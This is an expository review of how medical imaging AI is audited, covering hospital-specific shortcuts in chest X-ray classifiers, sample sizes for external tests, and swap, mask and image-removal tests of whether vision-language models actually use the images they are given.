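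A threshold that suits one hospital may also be wrong for another. *NeuroPlast* describes a pneumonia model trained on children's X-rays from Guangzhou, China. On X-rays from Qatar and Bangladesh, its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5% and its specificity was only 59.4%, but its AUC was still 0.949. The model ranked patients well but misclassified too many patients without pneumonia as having it, and a new threshold might largely correct this error.

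If patients at an outside hospital are easier to classify, they can hide a model's loss of performance there. AuntMinnie's *Accuracy of AI algorithms may drop with independent data* reports on a network trained to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.900 at the NIH and 0.924 at Rhode Island Hospital, but a network trained in Rhode Island scored 0.960 on the Rhode Island images. Comparing the two networks on the same images removes the differences between patients, but the gap of 0.036 is still ambiguous because the local network may have learned shortcuts specific to Rhode Island.

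### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues ran what they believed was the first external test of X-ray networks. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at the NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines used for inpatients, and its labels counted pneumonia even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

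The researchers trained networks with the same design on X-rays from the NIH, from Mount Sinai and from both, then tested them on new patients. The table gives the AUCs.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The pooled model, trained on NIH and Mount Sinai data, had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set, which fell significantly to 0.815 in Indiana. The 0.931 is suspicious even without the Indiana result, because the same model scored only 0.733 on NIH patients alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone.

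The disease rates explain the difference. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the X-rays without pneumonia. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, gives an AUC of 0.861.

Pairs of X-rays show how closely the pooled model's behavior matched this rule. In about 74% of the pairs that determine the combined AUC, the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the X-ray without pneumonia is from the NIH. Given its AUCs within each hospital, the model must have ordered at least 98% of these pairs correctly to reach 0.931 overall. When both X-rays came from the same hospital, it ordered 73% to 81% of pairs correctly.

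The pooled model also had the highest AUC in Indiana, even though its AUC fell the most. A large fall can therefore mean that a model's score was inflated at the hospitals it was trained on, even if the model does no worse than other models elsewhere.

### Changing only the disease rates

Zech and colleagues then ran an experiment in which the hospitals' patients and labels could not explain the result. They drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The "hospital alone" column in the table shows the AUC that a rule would get with each division if it could only recognise the hospital.

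| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | AUC, NIH and Mount Sinai | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at home. As the rates diverged, the AUC rose at home and fell in Indiana. The Indiana X-rays and their labels were the same throughout, so the widening gap must come from what the networks learned. This pattern is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than a single drop in AUC would be. The rise at home is better established than the fall in Indiana, where the confidence intervals overlap heavily.

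### Recognising the hospital

A network can use the hospital as a shortcut only if it can tell which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained a network to do this, and it correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 X-rays from NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana.

To see where this information lay, they divided the network's last image layer into a 7 by 7 grid and calculated a prediction from each cell. In 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, and every X-ray had at least 21 such cells. The corners contributed most, and some maps of the predictions highlighted the metal side markers that radiographers place there. Hiding the markers would probably not have stopped the network from identifying the NIH. However, the grid overstates how widely the information is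 spread, because cells in a late layer, like image tokens, also hold information from their surroundings. The photoacoustic study avoided this problem by cutting the images into pieces before training.

Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the risk. Another network separated portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency X-rays were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

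### How a real fall can go unnoticed

The models that were each trained at one hospital seem to have passed the test in Indiana. The NIH model's AUC was 0.750 at NIH and 0.725 in Indiana, and the Mount Sinai model's was 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.756 in Indiana. Neither difference was statistically significant. But each model did significantly worse at the other's hospital, and an auditor who had only the Indiana data might have concluded that both models work elsewhere. The result of an external test can therefore depend on which hospital the auditor chooses.

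Indiana also had only 39 pneumonia cases. The Mount Sinai model's 95% confidence interval there ran from 0.674 to 0.838, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight improvement to a fall of about 0.13. With so few cases, a real fall of 0.05 would have reached statistical significance only about one time in five.

The same intervals give a rough estimate of how many cases an auditor needs. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard errors, so the standard errors in Indiana were between 0.036 and 0.042. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.05 at the usual 5% significance level, the standard error must be no more than 0.05 / 2.8, or 0.018. When healthy cases are plentiful, the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of diseased cases. Halving it takes four times as many, and the required number comes to

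39 × (0.036 / 0.018)² ≈ 155 to 39 × (0.042 / 0.018)² ≈ 215.

An external test therefore needs roughly 200 positive cases to detect a fall of this size, assuming the AUC at the original hospital is known exactly. The NIH model's own test set had only about 260 pneumonia cases, so its original AUC is also uncertain, and allowing for this raises the requirement to roughly 600 positive cases.

Finding 200 pneumonia cases at Indiana's disease rate would take nearly 20,000 X-rays. The auditor can reduce the work by collecting every pneumonia case and a random sample of the other patients, because the AUC doesn't depend on the ratio of the two groups. Choosing only clear-cut cases would make the test too easy.

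### Shortcuts that travel

More cases make the test more precise, but they don't reveal a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. A model that relies on portable machines or chest drains may do well everywhere, because hospitals use them in much the same way. The invented marker model would pass at any hospital that also reserves digital letters for portable X-rays.

Shortcuts based on patients' characteristics can also work at an outside hospital. If a disease is more common in men at both hospitals, a model that recognises sex from the X-ray can use it to improve its predictions at both. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that networks could still recognise sex and projection on X-rays from an outside source, and warned that external testing alone may miss such shortcuts. Zech and colleagues note that a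 model that exploits common medical practice may generalise well but still be of little use to doctors.

A later COVID-19 study shows how hard it is to interpret success at one hospital and failure at another. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) retrained ten published model designs on 20,515 X-rays from a UK-wide database. They had removed all images from the Leeds area so that they could use Leeds as an outside test site, along with a hospital in Granada, Spain.

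| Test set | X-rays | AUC, all ten models | AUC, best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK database, held out | 824 | 0.63–0.75 | 0.75 |
| Leeds | 11,204 | 0.65–0.78 | 0.78 |
| Granada | 852 | 0.59–0.71 | 0.71 |

Many of the papers that introduced these designs had reported AUCs above 0.90. The retrained models did about as well in Leeds as on the database, but worse in Granada.

Projection could explain part of this pattern. In the training data, 83% of the X-rays with COVID-19 were AP views, compared with 65% of those without. Ranking patients by projection alone would give an AUC of 0.59, and it would give a similar advantage at any hospital that used AP views in similar proportions for the two groups. It would give none in Granada, because that dataset contains only PA views. The best model also produced more false positives on AP views in Leeds, as would be expected if it associated them with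 COVID-19.

But Granada differed in other ways. In the UK data, an X-ray was labelled positive if the patient tested positive between 14 days before the X-ray and 28 days after it, while in Granada the test had to be within 24 hours of the X-ray. Radiologists saw no sign of disease in 76 of Granada's 426 positive X-rays, and the best model missed 99% of these. If these X-rays really contain no sign of disease, even a perfect reader would have an AUC of only about 0.91. The model missed 94% of the mild cases and 33% of the severe ones, so a hospital's mix of mild and severe cases could change the model's results considerably.

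Harkness and colleagues also retrained the three best models on X-rays cropped to a box around the lungs, a common remedy that they expected to help by removing background cues. The cropped versions did slightly worse than the originals in Leeds, but two of the three did slightly better in Granada.

One would expect this if the full images contained cues that work in British hospitals but not in Spain, and the researchers suggest that lost annotations explain the decline in Leeds. The differences were small, however, and cropping had other drawbacks. Among Leeds patients with other kinds of pneumonia, the best model's error rate was 0.40 with full images and 0.51 with cropped ones.

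Cropping can't remove cues inside the box. Wires, tubes and the edge of the heart, which looks different depending on the projection, remained visible. The models still performed differently for men and women.

### How often developers test elsewhere

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 86 published algorithms that had been tested externally. Performance fell for 81% of them, by at least 0.05 for 49% and by at least 0.10 for 24%. A test with 39 cases would usually miss a fall of 0.05. Yu and colleagues note that external test sets are typically smaller than internal ones. They also advise caution when a model performs better on external data, since some of the test data may have leaked into training or the new patients may be unrepresentative.

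The review covered only algorithms with an external test, and most published models don't have one. Among more recent reviews, *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) found external tests for 27 of 78 models, and *Deep learning and hybrid architectures for atypical and complex bone fracture diagnosis* found them for 11 of 40. The median fall in accuracy for the ultrasound models was 0.064, and half of the models had a fall between 0.031 and 0.118.

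Tests described as "external" can also be less independent than the term suggests. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* counted 40 externally tested studies out of 213, but most of the 40 had only trained on one public benchmark and tested on another, such as the next year's edition of the same collection. Few studies tested on patients from several independent hospitals.

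*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found only six recent studies that met its criteria. All six models did worse on data from outside hospitals, and specificity often dropped the most. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of four public X-ray collections and tested them on the other three. Measures that depend on positive predictive value fell especially sharply, so AUC alone would have understated the problem. However, these measures also vary with how common the disease is in each collection.

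Public records rarely show whether a product on the market was tested at outside hospitals. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined 903 devices on the FDA's list, about three-quarters of them for radiology. According to the public documents, 56% of the devices had a clinical performance study and 24% had none. The documents for the rest did not specify whether there was one. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) found that 5% of 717 radiology devices had been tested prospectively, which means following new patients instead of using old images.

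Neither review counted tests at hospitals that had supplied no training data. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* has the closest figures. Of 691 devices, 18% had documents that gave the study's locations, with a median of four sites. Where the documents gave a sample size, the median was 300 patients, which would be too few to detect a fall of 0.05 reliably even if half of them had the disease.

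Products have had mixed results in independent tests. Hall (2026), in *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software*, reports a comparison of seven manufacturers' lung cancer products on the same group of patients. Sensitivity ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%. Different thresholds might explain some of this range, but differences between patients can't.

A fracture detector did better in a study of 500 consecutive patients at each of three hospitals in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. Its overall sensitivity was between 80% and 86% at every site, according to AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* (2026). The overall figures did not show a larger difference for wrists and hands, where sensitivity was 75% at one hospital and 91% to 94% at the other two.

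### What to add to an external test

An auditor can first train a network to predict the hospital, department or scanner from the image. The network will probably succeed, but this does not show that the disease model uses the same information. The result matters most when disease rates also differ between the sources. As with projection, the auditor can then report the AUC for predicting disease from the source alone, such as Zech and colleagues' 0.861, beside the disease model's AUC within each source.

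The auditor can also choose test patients for whom a suspected cue should no longer predict the disease.

| Suspected cue | Suitable test patients |
|---|---|
| Digital side marker | Patients at a hospital that uses digital letters on every X-ray |
| Chest drain | Emergency patients X-rayed before treatment |
| Projection | Patients who all had the same view |
| Patient's sex | A sample with equal disease rates in men and women |
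| Scanner | Patients assigned to machines regardless of how ill they are |

Patients at an outside hospital where the usual link between cue and disease is broken may also differ in other ways. Testing at a second outside hospital, with similar patients but the usual link, makes the comparison more informative. If the model does well at the second hospital and badly at the first, the cue is a much more likely explanation than a general difficulty with new hospitals. The auditor should write down the expected result before testing, since almost any drop in performance can be explained afterwards.

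The last addition is a silent trial, in which the model runs on a hospital's new patients but doctors don't see its answers. *AI as an intervention* explains that this tests the model on the hospital's own machines, patients and disease rates without affecting anyone's care. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial in the UK's National Health Service, where staff reviewed a chest X-ray system's answers afterwards and used them to choose its settings.

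A silent trial is particularly useful for detecting shortcuts created by treatment because the model can read images taken before treatment starts. If it reads each patient's first X-ray on arrival, for example, most patients with a pneumothorax won't yet have a chest drain for the model to rely on. But the auditor will still miss a shortcut that holds at the hospital, such as a difference between its wards' X-ray machines, unless they analyse the wards separately.

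Silent trials also need enough cases. A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day, 1% of them showing pneumonia, would need about 200 days to collect 200 cases, and someone would have to establish the correct diagnoses independently of the model. A 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found that no formal guidance exists for silent trials and that researchers differ widely in what they call a silent trial and what they report from it.

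## Auditing vision-language models that answer questions about images

Testing at another hospital changes the images that a model receives, but a VLM also receives text and may base its answer on that instead of the image. For example, a question may name a finding that is nearly always present in the benchmark, or the prompt may include a radiologist's report that already contains the answer.

*ModaLens* (2026) measured the effect of such a report on the 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma. The researchers asked 14 questions about each of 3,199 chest X-ray cases, then replaced the X-ray with one from another study, usually of the same patient. The answer changed in 20.94% of trials without the report and in 4.26% with it, so the model depended much less on the X-ray when it had the report. Neither figure alone measures how well the model uses images, because many answers should stay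 the same when both X-rays show the same patient. Relying on the report may be reasonable, since it is good evidence, but a high score on questions asked with the report does little to show that the model can read an X-ray.

### How much the words give away

A text-only control trained on the benchmark's own questions can do far better than an existing language model, because it also learns patterns in the benchmark, such as which answers tend to be right. *MIRAGE* describes a small language model trained on the questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it outperformed every frontier multimodal model in the comparison, and radiologists by more than 10% on average.

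GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. Auditors who tell a model that the image is missing can therefore underestimate how well it can answer from the text alone.

A VLM may use the image often even if it scores only slightly higher than its text-only control. In *When Evidence Vanishes*, Lan, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a question-only model on PathVQA, a collection of questions about pathology images. It answered 85.48% of 3,362 yes-or-no questions correctly, against 88.55% for a VLM trained with the images. But the VLM was right on about 302 of the 488 questions that the question-only model got wrong, and wrong on about 199 that the question-only model got right. The two models therefore disagreed on about 500 questions, though some of the disagreement may come from chance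 in training. The accuracy gap reflects only the net difference of about 100 questions, so it can't measure how often the image affects the answer.

### Swapping the X-ray

Lotfinia and colleagues combined text-only controls with image swaps and masks. They audited eight systems whose weights anyone can download: five VLMs, two text-only controls, and a chest X-ray classifier that receives only the image.

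The 2,548 yes-or-no questions come from three sources related to MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital:

- 452 questions ask about a finding that is present and that a radiologist has marked with a box.
- 1,400 ask about a finding that is present in 650 cases and absent in 750.
- 696 ask whether a sentence from a report describes the X-ray. In 576 of them, the sentence contains a planted error.

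For the questions about findings, the researchers kept the wording fixed and replaced the X-ray with another patient's. The correct answer for the new X-ray is the same as for the original in the same-label swap and the opposite in the opposite-label swap. A model that reads X-rays perfectly would change none of its correct answers in the same-label swap and all of them in the opposite-label swap. The *swap specificity premium* is the share of correct answers that change in the opposite-label swap minus the share that change in the same-label swap.

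| System | Accuracy, all questions | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label | Swap premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier | 72.2% (findings only) | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral Small 4 119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
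| MedGemma 27B, text only | 55.3% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, text only | 40.7% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

LLaVA-Med, a medical VLM, answered Yes to every question. Mistral Small's answers changed about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed, so the image affected its answers without making them more accurate. The answers of the other three VLMs and the image-only classifier changed with the label to some extent.

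These four systems kept roughly half of their correct answers when they should have reversed them. This could mean that they ignored the image half the time, or equally that they looked at it and misread it. Each question has one replacement X-ray with the finding and one without, so the premium equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 on the replacements. Gemma's premium of 30.9 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 65%, which a mediocre reader of X-rays would also get without ignoring any image.

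Because these swaps change the patient, they can also change the devices, other diseases and projection. When Lotfinia and colleagues kept only the 680 questions for which both replacements had the original's projection, the four systems' premiums fell from a range of 22.7 to 41.8 to a range of 16.1 to 33.5. Projection may therefore have helped the systems follow the label, although the smaller set of questions could also just be harder.

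The text-only version of MedGemma beat two of the VLMs on the full set of questions. It answered Yes to 92.6% of the questions about findings, so it scored 91.8% on the 452 cases where the finding was always present, 4.5 percentage points more than Gemma. Answering Yes every time would have scored 100% on those cases. Its balanced accuracy on all the questions about findings was 49.4%, no better than guessing.

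On the 1,976 questions that need the image, the three VLMs that used it beat this control by 4.6 to 10.4 points in balanced accuracy. The advantage did not extend to the report sentences, where Gemma and Qwen were almost 30 points more accurate than the control but within a point of it in balanced accuracy. Most of these sentences contained errors, so a system could gain accuracy just by answering No more often.

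The researchers repeated the swaps on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. Every system fell into the same group as before, though this was inevitable for the text-only controls. The four systems that used the image had premiums from 26.3 to 51.5. This is good evidence that the groups do not depend on one hospital's images, but the swaps do not show whether the systems relied on the disease itself or on something that accompanies it.

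### Hiding the marked region

Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the radiologist's box in the 452 marked cases. The *causal grounding rate* is the share of a system's correct answers that change when the box is hidden. The *grounding specificity premium* is this rate minus the share of correct answers that change under a control mask. The control mask is placed either in a corner of the image or at a matched position, usually the mirrored one.

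| System | Changed, marked region hidden | Changed, corner hidden | Changed, matched position hidden | Premium, corner | Premium, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 33.5% | 5.6% | 15.3% | 27.9 | 18.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 29.8% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 27.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 17.5% | 9.8% | 13.5% | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| Image-only classifier | 6.3% | 0.9% | 2.8% | 5.3 | 3.5 |

For Gemma and the corner mask, the premium works out as

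29.8 − 3.0 = 26.8.

The published value is 27.0. Gemma sometimes declined to answer, so the corner figure is calculated from 366 cases and the causal grounding rate from 352. The published premium uses only the cases in which Gemma answered for the original image and for each of the two masked versions.

All four premiums are reliably above zero, so hiding the marked region mattered more than hiding another area. For Qwen, however, most of the effect came from the presence of a mask, wherever it was placed. The effect also differed widely between findings, which the averages don't show. Hiding the box changed 48.0% of Gemma's correct answers about enlarged hearts but only 5.9% of those about effusion. The pattern was reversed for Qwen, at 3.0% for enlarged hearts and 25.0% for effusion. An auditor deciding whether to trust a system with a particular disease therefore needs the rate for that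 disease.

### The classifier that follows the label but not the box

The image-only classifier followed the label better than any VLM in the audit, yet hiding the marked region changed only 27 of its 430 correct answers (6.3%). This suggests that the classifier relies on cues outside that region, but several other explanations are possible, and the published figures allow a partial test of each.

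Some findings had more than one box, and the researchers hid only one at a time, leaving the others visible. In the 276 cases with a single box, the rate was 7.4%, so the visible boxes explain very little.

Two radiologists reviewed 120 of the boxes. One judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that only 47 did. Disease visible outside the box could therefore explain why many answers did not change when the box was hidden. But both radiologists rated every box around an enlarged heart as accurate, and hiding the heart still changed only 1.0% of the classifier's correct answers about heart enlargement.

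The classifier might have recognised enlarged hearts from a pacemaker or from fluid in the lungs. It might also have used the mask, because a black rectangle drawn to fit an enlarged heart is wide and so still indicates the heart's size.

The classifier leans towards answering Yes. It answered Yes in 95% of the marked cases, where Yes is always correct because every marked case has the finding. It also answered Yes to 76.6% of the questions about findings when the researchers replaced the X-ray with random noise, and to 84.0% when they replaced it with a photograph of a cat. The three VLMs that used the image never answered Yes when shown the noise or the cat.

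This difference could explain much of the gap between the classifier and the VLMs. Suppose two models depend equally on the marked region, but without evidence, one defaults to Yes and the other to No. Hiding the region will change only the second model's answers. However, the classifier's default on a chest X-ray with a black box may differ from its default on noise.

A mask can lower the classifier's score without changing its answer if the score stays on the same side of the threshold. The classifier's average confidence was 68.7% for the answers that changed and 91.2% for those that didn't. On the log-odds scale, where the threshold is 0, these averages correspond to about 0.8 and 2.3. A mask that lowered every score by 1 would reverse an answer at the first average and leave one at the second with a confidence of about 79%. Many unchanged answers may therefore have lost support. High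 confidence can't fully explain why the classifier changed its answers less often than Gemma, because Gemma was even more confident.

Lan and colleagues show that counting changed answers can miss much of the effect of hiding a region. They asked small VLMs whether a named region of a retinal photograph contained hard exudates, fatty deposits left by leaking blood vessels. For a model trained to copy a larger model's answers, hiding the region lowered accuracy by only 3.8 points. But when deposits were present, hiding the region cut the odds of the correct answer about 2.2 times as much as hiding a random area of the same size.

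Lan and colleagues then trained a second model to lose confidence when the region was hidden. Its accuracy on whole images was nearly the same as the first model's (80.4% against 80.5%), but the relative fall in the odds was about 7.6-fold when the region was blacked out. When the region was inpainted instead, the relative fall was 2.2-fold for the first model and 3.3-fold for the second. Much of the improvement was therefore specific to black masks, which the second model had seen in training.

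The image-only classifier may also have memorised some X-rays, because Lotfinia and colleagues trained it on about four-fifths of the replacement X-rays used in the swaps. This could have made it look better at following the label. However, its balanced accuracy was lower on questions whose original X-ray was in its training data (61.9%) than on the rest (66.9%), so there is no sign that memorisation helped it.

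The classifier's tendency to answer Yes is probably the most important explanation, but it followed the labels so well that it probably also used real evidence somewhere in the image. The low rate therefore doesn't establish reliance on outside cues. A better test would put the same boxes on X-rays of patients without the finding. If the classifier also answered Yes to these, its answers to the masked images would reflect a default or the mask itself. If it answered No to these but still answered Yes to masked X-rays of patients with the finding, it would have to be using evidence outside the box.

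### What radiologists do with the same images

Two radiologists answered the questions for 200 cases, half with the finding and half without. They scored 86.0% and 82.0%, compared with 50.0% to 73.0% for the eight systems. The systems that used the image were mainly worse at recognising that a finding was absent, with specificity 14 to 35 points below the radiologists'. The comparison somewhat favours the radiologists because they saw the X-rays at more than twice the width and height the systems received.

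The radiologists also read the masked X-rays, with instructions to use whatever remained visible. Hiding the marked region changed 38.4% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13.3% of the other's. For the three VLMs that used the image, the rate was 20.5% to 27.7% on the same cases. Even for boxes that one of the radiologists had rated as accurate, the two radiologists' rates were 62.2% and 24.4%. Because the radiologists differed this much, an auditor can't use human behaviour to set a pass mark for the causal grounding rate.

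Comparisons with doctors can mislead. On a separate set of 80 cases, all with the finding, three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%, while LLaVA-Med scored 100% because it always answers Yes.

### What removing the image measures

Removing the image is simpler than swapping it and needs no image from a second patient. Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JMed48k*, gave 20 VLMs 2,579 questions from the licensing examinations of 11 Japanese health professions, each with and without its images. They sorted the results into four groups: right both times, wrong both times, right only with the image, and right only without it. The net effect of the image is the share right only with it minus the share right only without it.

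| Models | Right only with the image | Right only without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families | 22–28% | Under 6% |
| Three open general models (Qwen3.5 397B, Gemma 4 31B, GLM-4.6V 9B) | About 20% | 7–10% |
| Medical models | 8–14% | 6–10% |

The images' net effect on accuracy was close to zero for the medical models, and slightly negative for one of them, Hulu-Med 14B. Images can change many answers even when their net effect is small, because the gains and losses cancel out. For Hulu-Med 4B, the net effect was 0.3 points, but removing the images changed whether the answer was right for 16.3% of questions.

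These results are not enough to conclude that medical training makes models ignore images. The medical models scored only 28% to 65% on the examinations' text-only questions, while the proprietary models scored 82% to 96%. Limited Japanese or limited knowledge could therefore have kept the medical models from using images they had read correctly. However, they did no better than chance on questions whose answer options were images, which supports the view that they got little from the images.

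How much the images helped depended on the questions as much as on the models. Images raised the proprietary models' scores by 5.7 points on the physicians' examination and 39.8 points on the public health nurses' examination. Almost half of the physicians' image questions used radiology images, and the proprietary models answered 68.1% of the radiology questions correctly without seeing them, because the text described the patient in detail. The nurses' questions mostly used charts and tables, whose contents the text didn't repeat. An examination with many radiology images may therefore be a weaker test of image use than one with mostly charts and tables.

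A model that answers correctly both with and without the image may still use the image when it has one. The image and the text may each be enough to answer the question, like redundant cues in an occlusion test. Swapping in an image with the opposite label can show whether the model uses the image, because the image and the text then support different answers.

The result also depends on what replaces the image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) compares five conditions: the real image, a blank image, the real image cut into patches and shuffled, no image, and a similar-looking image with a different recorded answer. The table gives the accuracy of four versions of Qwen2.5-VL 7B under the first four conditions, on 400 questions from four medical benchmarks.

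| Model | Real | Blank | Shuffled | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% |
| Further trained on medical text | 56.3% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 47.0% |
| Further trained on medical images | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% |
| CORAL, trained to change its answer when the image changes | 63.3% | 51.0% | 46.8% | 50.8% |

With a blank image, the original model's score falls by 13.0 points and that of the model trained on medical images by 12.5, which suggests that they depend on the image about equally. With no image at all, the scores fall by 22.0 and 4.0 points, which suggests that the original model depends on it much more. An auditor who ran only one of these tests could have reached either conclusion, depending on the test. Part of the original model's larger fall may reflect refusals or confusion when a question mentions an image that isn't there. In Lotfinia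 and colleagues' audit, Gemma refused to answer any question about a finding when it received no X-ray.

Replacing the image with a similar-looking one lowered scores by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks and by 48 to 61 points on general ones. However, the recorded answer may belong to a different question about the new image. If so, the original answer could still be right for the new image, and a model that kept it would not be making a mistake.

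Zafar and colleagues count how often a model is wrong with the real image and right with the shuffled one, and call this the visual hallucination rate. CORAL lowered it from 14.0% to 6.0%. But a model that ignores images completely would score 0% on this measure, because its answer would never change. The researchers acknowledge that CORAL gave the same answer to real and shuffled images more often than the original model did (69.8% against 51.8%). Some of its apparent improvement may therefore come from being less sensitive to the image, although its accuracy on real images also rose.

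### Erased lesions and the current frontier models

Most of these audits used open models or older proprietary ones. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) tested nine recent proprietary models, including Gemini 4, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It compared images containing a lesion with copies with the lesion erased, and also used images without lesions.

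| Model | Correct on images with a lesion | Still claims the erased lesion | Claims a lesion in lesion-free images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 75.8% | 42.0% | 19.4% |
| MedScope 4B (Qwen3.5 4B after training on edited images) | 84.9% | 9.6% | 7.6% |

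The frontier models were right on 83% to 89% of the images with lesions, but they also reported a lesion in 41% to 62% of the images from which it had been erased. A general tendency to report lesions explains only part of this, because the models reported them far less often in lesion-free images. The edited images must have contained something else that suggested a lesion, possibly a cue elsewhere in the image, a change in the surrounding tissue or a trace of the editing.

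MedScope, a small model trained on edited images, reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions as present and still recognised 84.9% of the real ones, so the task is possible. It could have learned to spot signs of editing instead of the absence of a lesion, but that would not explain why its false claims about lesion-free images also fell, from 19.4% to 7.6%. The frontier models' accuracy on ordinary images does not show how often they report erased lesions. GPT-6 Astra was slightly more accurate than Gemini 4 Argon on images with lesions but reported many more of the erased ones.

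### Whether the stated reasons match the evidence

A VLM can write an explanation with its answer, and a doctor might hope to use it to check what the model relied on. This works only if the image determines the stated reasons and those reasons determine the answer, and either condition can fail.

A model most obviously fails to base its reasons on an image when it has no image. In the *MIRAGE* experiments, frontier models from late 2025 described details of missing images in more than 60% of cases on average. With the extra instructions common in benchmark tests, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. When researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to make diagnoses from missing scans and photographs, it named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or no diagnosis. Its descriptions were at least as detailed as those of real images, so a reader couldn't have told them apart.

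A model's output can flag a missing image and still answer the question. In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) gave a frontier model 60 questions from the Italian state medical examination and replaced each image with a white rectangle. The instructions allowed the model to decline. Its responses flagged the problem with the image in 35 cases, but 29 of those still gave a confident answer.

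The researchers also tested whether the model would change its answers less often when it had seen the real image instead of a blank one. They first asked only whether it was sure, and it changed 62.5% of its answers with the real image and 51.8% with the blank one. When they claimed that three specialists favoured another answer, it changed 94.4% and 98.1%, respectively. How often the model kept its answers therefore did not indicate whether it had used an image. In one case, it called an electrocardiogram blank, then described an irregular heartbeat in it after being asked to reconsider. It later replied that it had perhaps seen something that wasn't there, and chose yet another answer.

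Confidence scores are not a reliable sign that a model's answer depends on the relevant region. Lotfinia and colleagues found that each system that used the image was, on average, less confident in correct answers that depended on the marked region than in correct answers that didn't.

Even when a model is given a real image, its explanation may not be based on it. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, gradually blurred everyday photographs. On one test of whether an object was present, about half of the answers stayed the same until even outlines had disappeared, and over 90% of these unchanged answers were correct. As the blur increased, some explanations shifted from describing the picture to repeating what is usually true of such objects, so an explanation that seems to describe an image may instead be general knowledge.

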